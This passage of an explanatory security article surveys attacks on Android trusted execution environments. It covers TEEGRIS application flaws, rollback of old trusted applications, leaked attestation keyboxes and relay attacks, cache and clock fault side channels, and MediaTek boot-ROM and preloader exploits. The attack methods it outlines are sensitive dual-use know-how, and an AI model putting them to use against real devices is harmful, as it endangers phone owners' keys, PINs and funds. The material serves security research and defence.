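| CVE-2021-25490, the downgrade | July 2021 | October 2021 | Keymaster no longer contains the old blob method |

The second patch covered models sold with Android 9 or later. The patches prevent further extractions as long as an attacker can't load the old Keymaster again. If someone has already copied a key, the website or app that relies on it has to replace it.

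### Other attacks on TEEGRIS

Samsung introduced TEEGRIS with the Galaxy S10 in March 2019. It replaced Kinibi on phones that use Samsung's own Exynos chips. Public information about TEEGRIS has been scarce, and Thalium's *ARM TrustZone*, a research post on Samsung's secure world, names only two earlier sources. One is Federico Menarini's 2019 investigation of the S10 for the security company Riscure.

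According to Keysight's *Breaking TEE Security Part 1* (2021), the TEEGRIS kernel has several good defences. It checks the addresses that trusted applications pass to it, which Qualcomm's kernel failed to do in 2016. It uses 19 permissions to limit what each application may do. It also loads programs at random positions in memory to make attacks harder, although only 32,768 positions are possible.

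These defences didn't stop Menarini, who already had control of Android. TEEGRIS follows a public standard from GlobalPlatform, an industry association, for passing requests to trusted applications. Each parameter in a request is either a number or a reference to a block of memory, and a separate label gives its type. An application has to check the label, because otherwise an attacker can send a number that the application treats as a memory address. Some of Samsung's applications skipped this check (Keysight, 2021).

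Menarini took over the application for HDCP, a copy-protection system for video. The application was allowed to use a kernel driver that gives access to physical memory, and he used this driver to remove the hardware protection from the secure world's memory. Android apps could then access that memory, as Keysight's *Breaking TEE Security Part 3* (2021) explains. Samsung had fixed the flaws by the end of 2019.

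The missing check was common. In the 2024 paper *GlobalConfusion*, Busch, Mao and Payer searched for it automatically in trusted applications from five secure operating systems. Of 80 distinct TEEGRIS applications, 17 lacked the check in at least one version, and seven still lacked it in the latest. The researchers confirmed these results by examining the code, but the two applications they exploited were on a Xiaomi phone.

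Samsung's trusted applications have had other memory errors since. VulDB's *Samsung Devices secfr Trustlet out-of-bounds write* (2025) records one that Samsung confirmed in April 2025, in a program called secfr. This is probably the program whose identifier spells SEC_FR in Busch and colleagues' list of TEEGRIS applications missing the check.

An attacker can also get keys by attacking the software beneath TEEGRIS. In *When Samsung meets MediaTek*, Rossi Bellom, Neveu and Viala (2024) attacked a Galaxy A22, a cheaper phone that runs TEEGRIS on a MediaTek chip. With only a USB connection, they used two flaws in the bootloader to take control of Android. Two more flaws, in the secure monitor, let them read the secure world's memory, up to 8 megabytes at a time. Keymaster has to decrypt a key into its own memory before using it, so they paused an operation at that moment and found the key.

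The researchers had planted this key and made it easy to recognise, but a real attacker would have to pick out an unknown key from the surrounding data. Still, this attack would work no matter how well Samsung encrypted its blobs. Quarkslab's *Attacking the Samsung Galaxy A Boot Chain* reports that most Samsung phones with MediaTek chips had at least the bootloader flaws.

Researchers have also looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. This is difficult on a phone because outsiders can't see what happens inside TrustZone. In *LightEMU*, Shan, Nissankararao and colleagues (2023) got around this by running trusted applications outside their secure operating systems. They tested eight applications from TEEGRIS and three other systems, and found three distinct crashes.

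*TÄMU* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that found no flaws in TEEGRIS. The researchers fuzzed 16 of its applications in five 24-hour runs each, and all 23 crashes came from gaps in their own emulator. The same project found 17 new flaws in three other secure operating systems, 13 of them in Xiaomi's MiTEE. This is mildly encouraging for Samsung, but the fuzzing reached only about 19% of the relevant TEEGRIS code, compared with 30% for MiTEE. The researchers also chose applications with simple inputs, and more complicated ones may well have more mistakes.

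### The argument against secret designs

Shakevsky and colleagues blame the Keymaster flaws partly on secrecy. Samsung and Qualcomm publish little about their secure software, so anyone checking the encryption must first spend a long time reconstructing it from the compiled program. In slides about the work, Shakevsky and colleagues claim an open standard would have prevented all of these problems. They want universities and companies to develop one together, as they did for TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, and to analyse it mathematically before anyone relies on it.

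This argument is convincing for the repeated IV. Cryptographers have known for decades that IVs must not repeat in this kind of encryption, and an outside reviewer would probably have questioned an option that let Android choose them. Google's published Keymaster code generates the IV internally. The researchers also recommend AES-GCM-SIV, a variant designed to withstand repeated IVs. Samsung's phones had passed a formal security certification, but it didn't prevent the mistake.

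An open standard would have done less to prevent the downgrade attack. Samsung had already designed a safe blob, and the attack worked because the old code was still in the product. A reviewer would have needed to examine the program Samsung shipped to find that code.

GlobalPlatform's standard is also public, and it still led programmers to make the same error for years. Busch and colleagues found that 33 of the 131 distinct applications that followed the standard, across five secure operating systems, lacked the check. They blame the standard for making the check optional. They propose that each application register the types it expects when it starts, so that the system can reject any request that doesn't match. They built this into OP-TEE, an open-source secure operating system, and suggested it to GlobalPlatform. If GlobalPlatform adopts it, every system that follows the standard could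 get the same protection.

Secrecy also did little to keep researchers out, because Samsung stored the TEEGRIS kernel and most trusted applications on the phone unencrypted, and Keymaster's debugging messages still contained the original names of many functions. Apple, by contrast, encrypted the Secure Enclave's firmware, which made outside study much harder until someone published a key in 2017.

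## Old trusted applications and leaked attestation keys on Android phones

Updates fix flaws in trusted applications, but on many Android phones an attacker can undo the fix by rolling back to the old version. Similarly, if an attestation key leaks, servers will accept attestations forged with it until they start rejecting that key. Both problems call for revocation, which means withdrawing trust from software or keys known to be bad. Most Android makers neglected to revoke old trusted applications. Google does revoke attestation keys, but many phones share each older key, so revoking one also affects owners who did nothing wrong.

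### Counting flaws in TrustZone systems

Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, collected 207 reports of flaws in TrustZone systems from 2013 to mid-2018, focusing on five suppliers: Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro, which maintains OP-TEE. They drew on public databases, makers' security bulletins, research papers and blog posts. They also reverse-engineered the secure software of one phone each from Samsung, Google and Huawei.

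The researchers sorted 187 of the flaws by type of programming error. In 121 of them, the software failed to check its inputs or outputs properly, the kind of mistake Beniamini exploited in both Widevine and the TrustZone kernel. Of these, 62 were in trusted applications and 52 in secure kernels. Most of the other 66 flaws involved badly configured memory protection, faulty security functions or programs interfering with each other.

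The secure systems also lacked defences that ordinary operating systems had used for years. One is to load programs at random positions in memory, as TEEGRIS later did. Of the five systems, only Qualcomm's did this for trusted applications, with roughly 500 possible positions, and none did it for the kernel. Beniamini (2017) calculated that an attacker would have an even chance of finding the right position within 355 guesses. A wrong guess only crashed the application, and the attacker could reload it and try again. Only Qualcomm's system used another common defence, the stack cookie, which is a random value placed next to a program's working data to reveal when an oversized input has overwritten it.

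Of the 207 flaws, 124 had an entry in CVE, the main public database, and a severity score. Cerdeira and colleagues compared these with the entries for Linux over the same period and suggested that the makers of secure systems were using weaker development methods. However, their figures show that the difference comes entirely from Qualcomm:

| System | Flaws in the database | Critical or severe | Share |
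|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm's secure system | 92 | 71 | 77% |
| All other secure systems | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| Linux | 1,647 | 496 | 30% |

Qualcomm's count may be high because the company reports its flaws more diligently, as Cerdeira and colleagues warn, so it doesn't show that Qualcomm's system is the least secure. Counts also depend on what outsiders can see. The database had three entries for OP-TEE, but the researchers found 36 more flaws because its source code and change history are public. They could not do the same for the commercial systems, so Huawei's three entries are weak evidence that its system was safer.

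### How a version counter should block old software

Trusted applications are signed files in Android's ordinary storage. When the phone needs one, Android passes the file to the secure world, which checks the signature and runs it. An attacker who controls Android can therefore pass the secure world an outdated file whose signature is still valid.

A version counter prevents a phone from going back to an older version of a trusted application. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) describes how OP-TEE does this. The signed part of each application includes an identifier and a version number, and the phone records the newest version it has accepted. The secure system refuses an application with a lower number than the one on record. If the number is higher, it loads the application and updates the record.

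The record must be stored where Android can't reset it. OP-TEE uses a replay-protected memory block, a part of the phone's flash storage that accepts a change only if it comes with a code computed from a secret key, which the secure world has but Android doesn't. The block also counts changes, so an attacker can't record a valid message and send it again later. Some phones can use fuses instead.

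The maker still has to raise the version number when it fixes a flaw, because the phone treats two versions with the same number as equally current. A counter also can't help when the current program still contains the old code, as with the downgrade of Samsung's key blobs.

### Counters that stayed at zero

Qualcomm already had a version counter when Beniamini, by then on Google's Project Zero security team, checked whether phone makers were using it. He examined more than 45 firmware images from makers including Google, Samsung, LG and Motorola. In all but one, every trusted application had the version number zero.

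Beniamini knew that several of the phones had contained the Widevine flaw he exploited in 2016, so a lack of known flaws could not explain the unchanged numbers. Google had patched the flaw on the Nexus 6 without raising the number. An attacker could therefore put the old Widevine application back on a patched phone and repeat the 2016 attack, with no more access than that attack had needed.

Trustonic's Kinibi had no working rollback counter before version 400. Beniamini confirmed this on a Galaxy S7 Edge by loading an old copy of its fingerprint application. He then took control of an old version of a one-time password application through a flaw that Samsung had already fixed. Samsung replied that the newer Kinibi prevented rollback and that its phones had supported this since the Galaxy S8. Its earlier phones with Exynos chips stayed vulnerable, and Beniamini doubted that an update could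 protect them without suitable hardware to store a counter.

Beniamini suggested several reasons why makers left Qualcomm's counter unused. Keeping a separate count for each application required the maker to set a particular fuse, which was risky on phones that customers already owned. Some makers had given many applications the same identifier, so they couldn't revoke one without affecting the others. Google's phones, including the newer Pixels, couldn't use the counter because Google let owners install older versions of Android.

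His firmware collection shows that the problem affected several large makers, but it wasn't a representative sample, so it can't be used to estimate what share of phones was at risk.

### Known flaws on fully updated phones

Busch, Mao and Payer measured the problem on a larger scale by collecting 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from the five biggest Android makers, which together sold more than 65% of Android phones. The images contained 35,541 copies of 293 distinct trusted applications. They then matched these applications against 37 publicly known flaws.

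They found 2,582 vulnerable copies. In only 22 cases had the maker later raised the counter to block the vulnerable version. On 29 of the 51 models, the newest firmware would still accept at least one application with a known flaw. Added up by maker, the results are:

| Maker | Models studied | Models that accept a known bad application | Maker raised any counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 22 | 16 | Yes |
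| Xiaomi | 9 | 4 | No |
| Oppo | 9 | 5 | No |
| Vivo | 7 | 4 | No |
| Transsion | 4 | 0 | No |

Samsung looks worst here even though it was the only maker that raised counters. Researchers have studied its phones more closely, so there were more known flaws to check for. Sixteen models from the other four makers, including all of Transsion's, had no publicly known flaw to check for. These phones count as unaffected, but they would probably accept an old application just as readily if someone found a flaw in one. All 13 remaining Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo models were affected.

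The figure of 29 comes from reading version numbers in firmware, and a phone might have another protection that this method misses. To check, the researchers tried loading old applications on four phones they had updated and then rooted. Three of the phones had a total of 21 applications with known flaws, and all 21 loaded. The researchers could crash 15 of them, which suggests that the old flaws were still reachable. The Galaxy S10 rejected one other application because Samsung had raised that application's counter, so the mechanism works when a maker uses it.

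On the same S10, with firmware from January 2023, the researchers took control of the HDCP copy-protection application by following a published blog post, even though Samsung had by the end of 2019 fixed the HDCP flaws that Menarini found. They also took over the keyinstall application on a Xiaomi Redmi 9A. Xiaomi had never included it on that model, but the phone accepted a copy from another phone's firmware. Removing a faulty application in an update doesn't prevent the attack, because an attacker can still supply the old file.

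Busch and colleagues also noticed that raising a counter on only some models can help attackers. After fixing a critical flaw in the Widevine application, Samsung raised its counter on the Galaxy A10 but not on the S10, A40 or S20, whose applications shared the same code. Anyone comparing firmware could see from the A10 which application had a serious flaw and then attack the other phones. The researchers argue that such uneven use may do more harm than good overall. That seems hard to establish, since attackers can also learn a lot by comparing the code before and after a fix. The paper's advice to raise the counter on every affected model before announcing the flaw is sound in any case. When Samsung did raise a counter on its Exynos phones with TEEGRIS, it took an average of 245 days after publishing the flaw.

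Samsung told the researchers that it applies rollback prevention to models released after the Galaxy S22. It said it could not do the same for the phones they had reported because that would require a very large update, including to its internal infrastructure. The researchers had already seen regular counter increases on the S21 and S22. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek had not replied by publication. BeanPod, the system Xiaomi uses on its MediaTek phones, has no counter in its application format, so Xiaomi couldn't have solved the problem just by increasing a counter.

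Since the Pixel 6, Google has included trusted applications in its phones' signed firmware instead of loading them from Android's storage. This prevents an attacker from replacing a single application with an older version, but other companies can't easily add their own.

At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp demonstrated a rollback attack on a fully updated Xiaomi Redmi Note 11 in *Not To Be Trusted*. The phone's current version of keyinstall was no longer vulnerable, but they used root access to Android to load an old version that was. They then used a flaw in BeanPod to reach the secure monitor.

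Keyinstall was vulnerable because it lacked the type check that Busch and colleagues had found missing from many trusted applications. The accompanying article, also called *Not To Be Trusted*, reports that GlobalPlatform has since changed its standard to make this check explicit. This should prevent the mistake in new applications, but it doesn't stop phones from loading the old ones.

### What an Android phone can prove about itself

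When an app creates a key, it can ask Keymaster or KeyMint for an attestation, which is a certificate that describes the key and the phone. The certificate records whether the key is in secure hardware, whether the bootloader is locked, and whether the phone started an unmodified operating system. The secure hardware signs it with an attestation key, and further certificates link that key to Google's root certificate. The app sends this chain of certificates to a company's server, which checks each signature and checks that the chain ends with Google's root certificate.

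From Android 8.0, manufacturers had to install Google-supplied attestation keys in the factory, according to Google (2019). Google gave the same key to a large batch of phones because companies could use a permanent key unique to each phone to track its owner from one app to another. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) gives the minimum batch size as 100,000 phones.

### How keyboxes leak

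A keybox is the package that delivers attestation keys and their certificates to a phone maker. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, part of the documentation for a tool that checks attestations, explains that many makers encrypt the keybox they store on the phone. Only that phone's secure hardware can decrypt it, so a copy is useless elsewhere. But development tools often also accept unencrypted keyboxes for testing. If a maker or supplier uses one in a phone it sells, anyone who finds the file can copy the key. Google forbids using unencrypted keyboxes in phones that are sold, but it can't fully automate the check and relies partly on audits and the makers' assurances.

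Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes a phone maker that exposed attestation keys itself. The firmware update for one of its devices contained a keybox, and the maker published the keys needed to decrypt it. Guardsquare, which sells protection for mobile apps, doesn't name the company. Attackers can also extract attestation keys by exploiting flaws in the secure world, like those that let Beniamini take the Keymaster keys from a Nexus 6.

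The owner of an altered phone can use a leaked keybox to make the phone look genuine. Software on the phone intercepts an app's attestation request before it reaches the secure hardware, then creates a certificate that describes a locked, unmodified phone and signs it with the leaked key. The server receives a valid certificate chain that ends at Google's root. Better secure hardware in the phone would not prevent this, because the attack bypasses it.

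Attestation specialists disagree about how much harm leaked keys cause. A-SIT Plus thinks they mainly interest owners who want to run modified software on their own phones, and perhaps attackers with a particular target. Criminals who spread malware widely would need a constant supply of fresh keys, and phishing is cheaper. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) says that criminals were using leaked keyboxes to defeat online identity checks in August 2026. Licel sells a service that detects such keys, so it has an incentive to present the threat as serious, and its announcement gives no count of frauds.

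Few apps request these certificates directly. *KeyDroid* (2025), a survey of Android apps, found that developers requested attestation for only 0.98% of the keys their apps created. Other apps use Play Integrity, a Google service that checks the phone for the app, and Licel says leaked keyboxes can pass that check too. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) studied 6,281 apps that call Play Integrity and found that most of the calls came from third-party code inside the apps. These counts don't show how many services would accept a phone using a leaked key, because that decision usually happens on a server that researchers can't inspect.

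### Revoking a key that 100,000 phones share

Google mainly responds to a leaked key by adding its certificate's serial number to a public revocation list. The original certificates contained the address of a conventional list, but Google found that system too inflexible and replaced it. Servers now download a file that gives the status of each revoked or suspended certificate, sometimes with a reason such as a leaked key or a software flaw. A server that doesn't check the list will still accept the leaked key, because its signatures remain mathematically valid.

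Revoking a leaked key also makes phones that nobody has tampered with fail the check if they have the same key. *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says that Google usually revokes leaked keys within several days of discovering them. Revocation may take longer if many phones would be affected, and Google usually waits if it can give those phones new keys securely.

Estimates of how long leaked keys remain useful vary widely. A-SIT Plus cites reports from Android modders that traded keyboxes often last between a few days and two weeks. Licel says it sees malicious use of keyboxes an average of two months before Google revokes them. Both figures may be right, because they start from different points. A keybox shared openly is easy for Google to find, while one kept within a small group can stay in use much longer. The revocation list can't be used to determine how long leaked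 keys last, because it contains only the leaks Google has discovered.

### Attestation keys that phones create themselves

Google's longer-term solution is remote key provisioning, which removes the secret keys from the factory. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the process:

1. The phone's secure hardware generates its own key pair. The private key never leaves it.
2. The manufacturer reads the public key in the factory and sends it to Google.
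3. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the secure hardware creates a set of attestation keys. It signs a request for certificates with its private key from step 1.
4. Google's server checks the request against the public key from the factory and returns short-lived certificates.
5. The phone repeats steps 3 and 4 when the certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

Manufacturers no longer have a keybox to leak. The phone gives each app a different attestation key, which protects the owner's privacy without a shared batch key. Google also splits the work between servers so that the one that identifies the phone has no access to its attestation keys.

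Revocation becomes much more precise because Google can block a single phone, or stop issuing certificates to all phones with a known flaw until they receive an update. Certificates could last up to two months under the original plan, but phones now replace their keys every 14 days, so a stolen attestation key is useful only briefly. An attacker who extracted the private key from step 1 could presumably keep requesting new certificates until Google blocked that phone.

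Bires wrote in 2022 that Google would require remote provisioning with Android 13, but factory keys remained an option until Android 15. Phones that launch with Android 16 can use only remote provisioning. In February 2026, Google introduced a new root certificate, and since April all phones with remote provisioning have used it exclusively.

Older phones with factory keys can't move off the old root. A company that wants to serve their owners has to keep accepting that root, so it will also accept a keybox whose leak hasn't been discovered. It could require remote provisioning instead, but would then turn away many older phones. A-SIT Plus considers this requirement reasonable for services that need high security, but rejects the claim that every factory key is easy to steal, because many makers encrypted their keyboxes properly.

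### Borrowing another phone's attestation

Remote provisioning doesn't stop an altered phone from using another phone's attestation. In a relay attack, software on the altered phone forwards the server's challenge over the internet to a second phone, which produces the certificate. The altered phone then presents that certificate as its own.

Guardsquare describes two ways attackers have set this up. Some keep a leaked keybox on the second phone, which lets many people use the key without seeing it and makes Google less likely to find it. Remote provisioning defeats this method. Others use a second phone with a flaw in its startup software, which lets it report a locked bootloader while running a modified system. This method still works, and the flaw Guardsquare cites affects several models that already use remote provisioning.

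An attacker may not need a flaw in the second phone. Le Guevel (2026), writing for Quarkslab, relayed requests to an unaltered phone and inserted its genuine certificates into an app on a rooted one. He tested this on demonstration apps and a server that he published with the article, so his results don't show how a bank's defences would respond. The private key stays on the unaltered phone, so an attacker has to keep relaying if the server requests more signatures.

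Revocation does little against this last attack because no key has leaked and the signing phone is intact. Guardsquare advises companies to look for other signs, such as a remotely provisioned key that appears on several different phones. To do this, the server has to collect its own information about each phone, some of which comes from the Android system that the attacker may control.

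## Attacks through the hardware on Qualcomm and MediaTek phones

The attacks on Android phones described so far relied on faulty code, outdated programs or leaked keys. Attacks through the hardware can work even when the secure world's software has no conventional bug. An attacker can learn secrets from the traces a secure-world program leaves in caches it shares with Android, or from a chip's electromagnetic signals, which vary with the data it is processing. An attacker can also disturb a chip so that it makes a mistake during a security check. Some of these attacks need laboratory equipment, while others run as software on the phone.

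### A signing key read through the cache

In *Hardware-Backed Heist*, Ryan (2019) of the security company NCC Group extracted a private key from Qualcomm's Keymaster without running any code in the secure world. The attack used a rooted Nexus 5X, which gave Ryan full control of Android.

The key was for ECDSA signatures, each of which uses a new secret number called the nonce. If m is the hash of the message, x the private key, k the nonce and G a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, the signature consists of two numbers:

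r = the X coordinate of k × G

s = (m + r·x) / k

The arithmetic is modular, which means that results wrap around at a fixed large number. The values r, s and m are not secret, so anyone who learns k can rearrange the second equation to get the private key:

x = (s·k − m) / r

An attacker with many signatures can recover the key from a few bits of each nonce. According to Ryan, four known bits from each of about 80 nonces reliably reveal a 256-bit key. These add up to 320 bits, more than the key contains, and a technique called lattice reduction can combine them.

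Ryan obtained the bits by watching the caches. The labels on cached data stop Android from reading the secure world's entries, but they don't hide which parts of the cache the secure world uses. Ryan's software filled part of a cache with its own data, let Keymaster run for a moment, and then checked which of the software's entries were missing. A missing entry meant Keymaster had just used that part of the cache.

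Earlier cache attacks on TrustZone could not follow a program closely enough to see the order of its steps. Ryan solved this by using a second core to repeatedly interrupt the one running Keymaster. At each interruption, the secure monitor passed control to Android, as it normally does to keep Android responsive. Before Keymaster resumed, Ryan's code inspected the caches and the branch target buffer, where the processor records recent jumps in a program. The buffer shows the program's path to within 16 bytes of code, whereas the caches show only 64-byte blocks.

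Qualcomm's programmers had prepared for cache attacks. To calculate k × G, Keymaster worked through the nonce k in groups of four bits and used each group to choose from a table of eight values. Reading only the value it needed would have revealed the choice through the cache, so Keymaster read all eight every time, starting at a random place in the table, and kept one. But the code that marked the value to keep took a different path for that value, which left a trace in the branch target buffer. Ryan combined this trace with the cache's record of where the reading had started and got the first three bits of the nonce. Another branch in the code revealed the last bit.

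The attack slowed each signature to about four seconds, so collecting 12,000 of them took 14 hours. Ryan got the four bits from only 102 of them, and the bits from two of those were wrong. Ryan's program couldn't identify those two, so it tried random selections of 84 signatures, each with about a 3% chance of containing no errors. The fifth selection revealed the key, after two minutes of computing. On average, the search would have taken about 34 selections and less than 15 minutes.

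Ryan extracted one app's signing key. Extracting another would take a similar number of signatures, and a key that requires a fingerprint for every use would be much harder to attack. The attack would have failed on the Pixel XL, which used the same algorithm, because its code had no branch at the critical point.

Because the leak came from a few branches in Keymaster, Qualcomm could fix it with an update. Ryan reported it in March 2018, and Qualcomm had a fix by October. Phone makers and mobile operators then spent six months recertifying their software before the public learned of the leak in April 2019. Qualcomm listed 35 affected chipsets under CVE-2018-11976. Later firmware for the Nexus 5X also cleared the branch target buffer when switching worlds, probably in response to the Spectre attacks. It did not clear the caches, so other secure programs could still leak secrets that affect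 how they use memory.

### Errors caused by the phone's own clock

An attacker who controls Android may also be able to cause calculation errors in the secure world. In *CLKscrew*, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017) did this on a Nexus 6 using only a malicious driver in Android's kernel. Phones save power by constantly adjusting the speed and voltage of their processor cores, and Android's kernel controls these settings. The Nexus 6 hardware accepted settings far outside the recommended range, and those settings stayed in effect when a core switched to the secure world.

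A processor works in steps, or ticks, set by its clock. During each tick, signals travel through the circuits and have to arrive before the next tick begins:

time per tick ≥ longest signal path + time to store and pass on a value + a constant for the chip

Raising the clock speed shortens the time between ticks, and lowering the voltage makes signals take longer to cross the circuit. Either change can make a signal arrive late, in which case the circuit continues with an old value. The Nexus 6 has a top speed of 2.65 GHz, which allows 0.38 nanoseconds per tick. Tang and colleagues briefly raised the speed to 3.69 GHz, or 0.27 nanoseconds per tick. Each core has its own clock, so they could overclock the core running the secure program while their own code ran normally on another.

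The researchers first attacked a program that decrypted data inside TrustZone with a secret AES key. AES scrambles data in a series of rounds, and an error in one byte at the right round makes the output reveal information about the key. The researchers needed 20 attempts on average to produce such an error. By comparing the correct and faulty results, they reduced the 2^128 possible keys to 3,650 in about 12 minutes. This shows that the technique works, but it is weaker evidence about commercial software because the researchers had added code to the program to track the errors. Ryan describes the program as intentionally flawed.

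The second target was the phone's real check on trusted applications. The check uses a public number, N, which is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the two primes can create valid signatures, but no known method can find them when N has 2,048 bits. The attack corrupts N while the secure world is preparing to use it. The corrupted number is no longer the product of two large primes, and it may be easy to factor. As a small example, 10,403 is 101 × 103, but an error in one digit could turn it into 10,803, which is 3 × 13 × 277. The attacker picks a corrupted value that the error produces repeatedly, factors it in advance, and prepares a signature that will pass the check when the error produces that value.

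The fault had to hit a stretch of 65,000 clock cycles in a process lasting 1.08 billion, so Tang and colleagues watched the cache to time it. In 6,000 attempts, they corrupted the RSA modulus N 1,153 times and got 805 different values, of which they could factor 38. They chose one of these and reproduced it about once in every 65 attempts. The phone then accepted a version of the Widevine application that they had signed themselves.

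Preparing the attack was harder than these figures suggest. To find the right settings, the researchers installed older firmware with a known TrustZone flaw, which let them see how each attempt changed N. They say this only sped up the search and that an attacker could use side channels instead. Someone attacking a different model would have to find new settings.

An update to Keymaster could stop the leak Ryan found, but Tang and colleagues saw no simple fix for their attack. The chip could refuse unsafe speeds and voltages, but the safe limits are known only after manufacturing and vary even between chips of the same design. Phone makers also use the same voltage regulator with different processors, and the Nexus 6 shared its regulator with the Galaxy Note 4. Secure software could run important checks twice or add random delays, but repeating checks uses more power, and an attacker who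 watches the cache may be able to adjust for the delays. The makers of the chip and phone reproduced the fault within three weeks and were working on countermeasures when the paper appeared.

### A fused key measured from outside the chip

Neither of these attacks extracted a fused key. In 2016, Matthew Green suggested that reading Apple's fused key would take something like an electron microscope. In *Let's Take it Offline*, Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues (2021) described a slow attack that used a magnetic probe to recover the complete UID key of an iPhone 4, an old model with no Secure Enclave.

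The researchers first exploited a flaw in the phone's boot ROM to make its encryption engine process as much data as they liked. They opened the phone, removed a metal cover and placed the probe next to the processor. The strength of the signals it picked up varied slightly with the number of bits that changed inside the engine. For each byte of the key, they predicted these changes for all 256 possible values and looked for the value whose predictions best matched the measurements. They collected 500 million measurements, although no key needed more than 300 million. The measurements took two weeks and the analysis another week.

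With the UID key, they could test passcodes on graphics cards. An eight-digit code that would take up to 92 days to find on the phone took at most five hours on one card. For shorter codes, three weeks of measurement is not worthwhile, since the same boot ROM flaw lets an attacker try every six-digit code on the phone in about a day. In a talk listed in *Hardwear.io Netherlands 2022 Links*, the iOS hacker tihmstar gave the time for eight digits as 27 minutes on a single card.

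No update can stop the encryption engine from giving off these signals. Apple says its chips have included countermeasures since the A9 in 2015. On newer iPhones, an attacker would also have to control the Secure Enclave, because the main processor can't use the enclave's UID key. Lisovets and colleagues had gained this control on an iPhone 7 and could make the enclave's encryption engine process data of their choice, but they couldn't predict whether measuring its signals would reveal the key.

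Newer chips are harder to measure because they are faster and more complex. *Reality Check on Side-Channels* tested the Arm Cortex-A72, a core used in many smartphones, and found that basic methods failed where more advanced ones did better. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports recovering ECDSA secrets in tests on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Fairphone 4, which has a Qualcomm Snapdragon 750G. Earlier work had covered only hardware from before 2019.

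### Electromagnetic pulses against MediaTek's boot ROM

A coil held close to a chip can also send pulses into it and make it skip an instruction. The Donjon, the security research team at Ledger, which sells devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, used this method on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300 (MT6878), a recent chip made on a 4-nanometre process. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes how the team ran its own code during the boot ROM stage, at the processor's highest privilege level.

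MediaTek's boot ROM normally loads a program called the preloader from the phone's storage and checks its signature. If it can't find a valid preloader, it accepts a few repair commands over a cable. Two of these commands read and write memory, but the boot ROM lets them access only a short list of addresses. The Donjon tried to disturb the chip just as it checked an address.

The researchers' first useful fault was meant to skip the check on a read command, but it accidentally made the boot ROM send out its entire code and working memory. From this, they learned where the boot ROM stored the address of its next instruction. They then used a pulse to get past the check on a write command and replaced that address, which sent the processor to code of their choice. The boot ROM had a random stack cookie to detect overflows, but this didn't stop them because they could write directly to the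 location they wanted.

The team could make about one attempt per second, restarting the chip each time, and between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeeded, so a success took roughly two to 17 minutes on average. Even at the lower rate, an attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding within an hour. These times don't include opening the phone, removing its main board and connecting it to laboratory equipment. The first success took the team about three months, from February to May 2025, but others could repeat the attack faster because the Donjon had already published designs for its equipment.

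Ledger doesn't report using this attack to recover a passcode or anyone's data. An attacker who controls the boot ROM could probably start a modified secure operating system with no limit on passcode guesses. They could also move the guessing to faster computers if software can read the chip's keys, as it could on Beniamini's Nexus 6.

MediaTek informed the phone makers but can't repair the chips already in phones, because their boot ROM is permanent.

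### A separate flaw that MediaTek could patch

In March 2026, the Donjon demonstrated a much quicker attack on another part of MediaTek's startup process. The researchers connected a CMF Phone 1, made by Nothing, to a laptop by USB. Within 45 seconds and without starting Android, they recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the recovery phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets, according to Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds*. Anyone with a recovery phrase can take the money in the wallet.

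This attack used CVE-2026-20435, a logic error in the preloader, and needed no electromagnetic pulses. Some reports have confused it with the boot ROM attack. HEAL Security, a news aggregator, appears to mix the earlier attack's success rate into its account of the later one. The differences matter to anyone who owns one of these phones:

| | Boot ROM attack | CVE-2026-20435 |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | December 2025 | March 2026 |
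| Cause | A pulse makes the processor skip a check | A mistake in the preloader's code |
| What the attacker needs | The phone's main board and laboratory equipment | The phone, a laptop and a USB cable |
| Time once prepared | 100 to 1,000 seconds on average | About 45 seconds |
| Demonstrated result | The attacker's code runs with the highest privileges | PIN, storage and wallet secrets |
| Repair | None for existing chips | Software update |

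Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), a copy of the public record, describes the flaw as a possible reading of "device unique identifiers". This understates what the Donjon showed, and the record's classification of the flaw as insufficiently protected credentials fits better. The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* explains that the attacker copies over USB the keys that protect the phone's encryption, then decrypts the storage on another computer. The Block refers to full-disk encryption, although newer Android phones use file-based encryption. In either case, the result resembles Beniamini's attack of 2016, because software could read keys that should never have left the phone. The Donjon team probably found the PIN by trying codes on the other computer, so a long password should take much longer to find.

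MediaTek sent phone makers a fix on 5 January 2026, eight weeks before it published the flaw. MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) says the company knew of no attacks that used any of the flaws it lists. Owners are protected only once they have installed the update from their phone's maker. A thief might also try to reinstall the old preloader, which should fail if the phone has working rollback protection.

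Charles Guillemet, Ledger's chief technology officer, said the flaw could affect millions of phones that combine MediaTek processors with Trustonic's secure operating system, Kinibi. Trustonic rejects the blame, saying that the same version of Kinibi is secure on other companies' chips and that not all MediaTek chips use Kinibi, according to Particle News' *Reports point to wider impact from MediaTek TEE flaw*. The public record supports Trustonic, since it places the error in MediaTek's preloader and doesn't mention Kinibi. If Kinibi isn't the cause, phones that run a different secure operating system on the same chips may be vulnerable too.

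The record lists 35 MediaTek chips, including the MT6878, the chip targeted in the boot ROM attack. A phone with that chip can have both problems, and the update fixes only one.

According to The Block, Ledger's researchers estimated that the flaw could affect 25% of Android phones. They demonstrated the attack on one model, and many phones with an affected chip may since have received the fix. The figure is better understood as a rough guess at the share of phones with the relevant hardware and software than as the share a thief could open.

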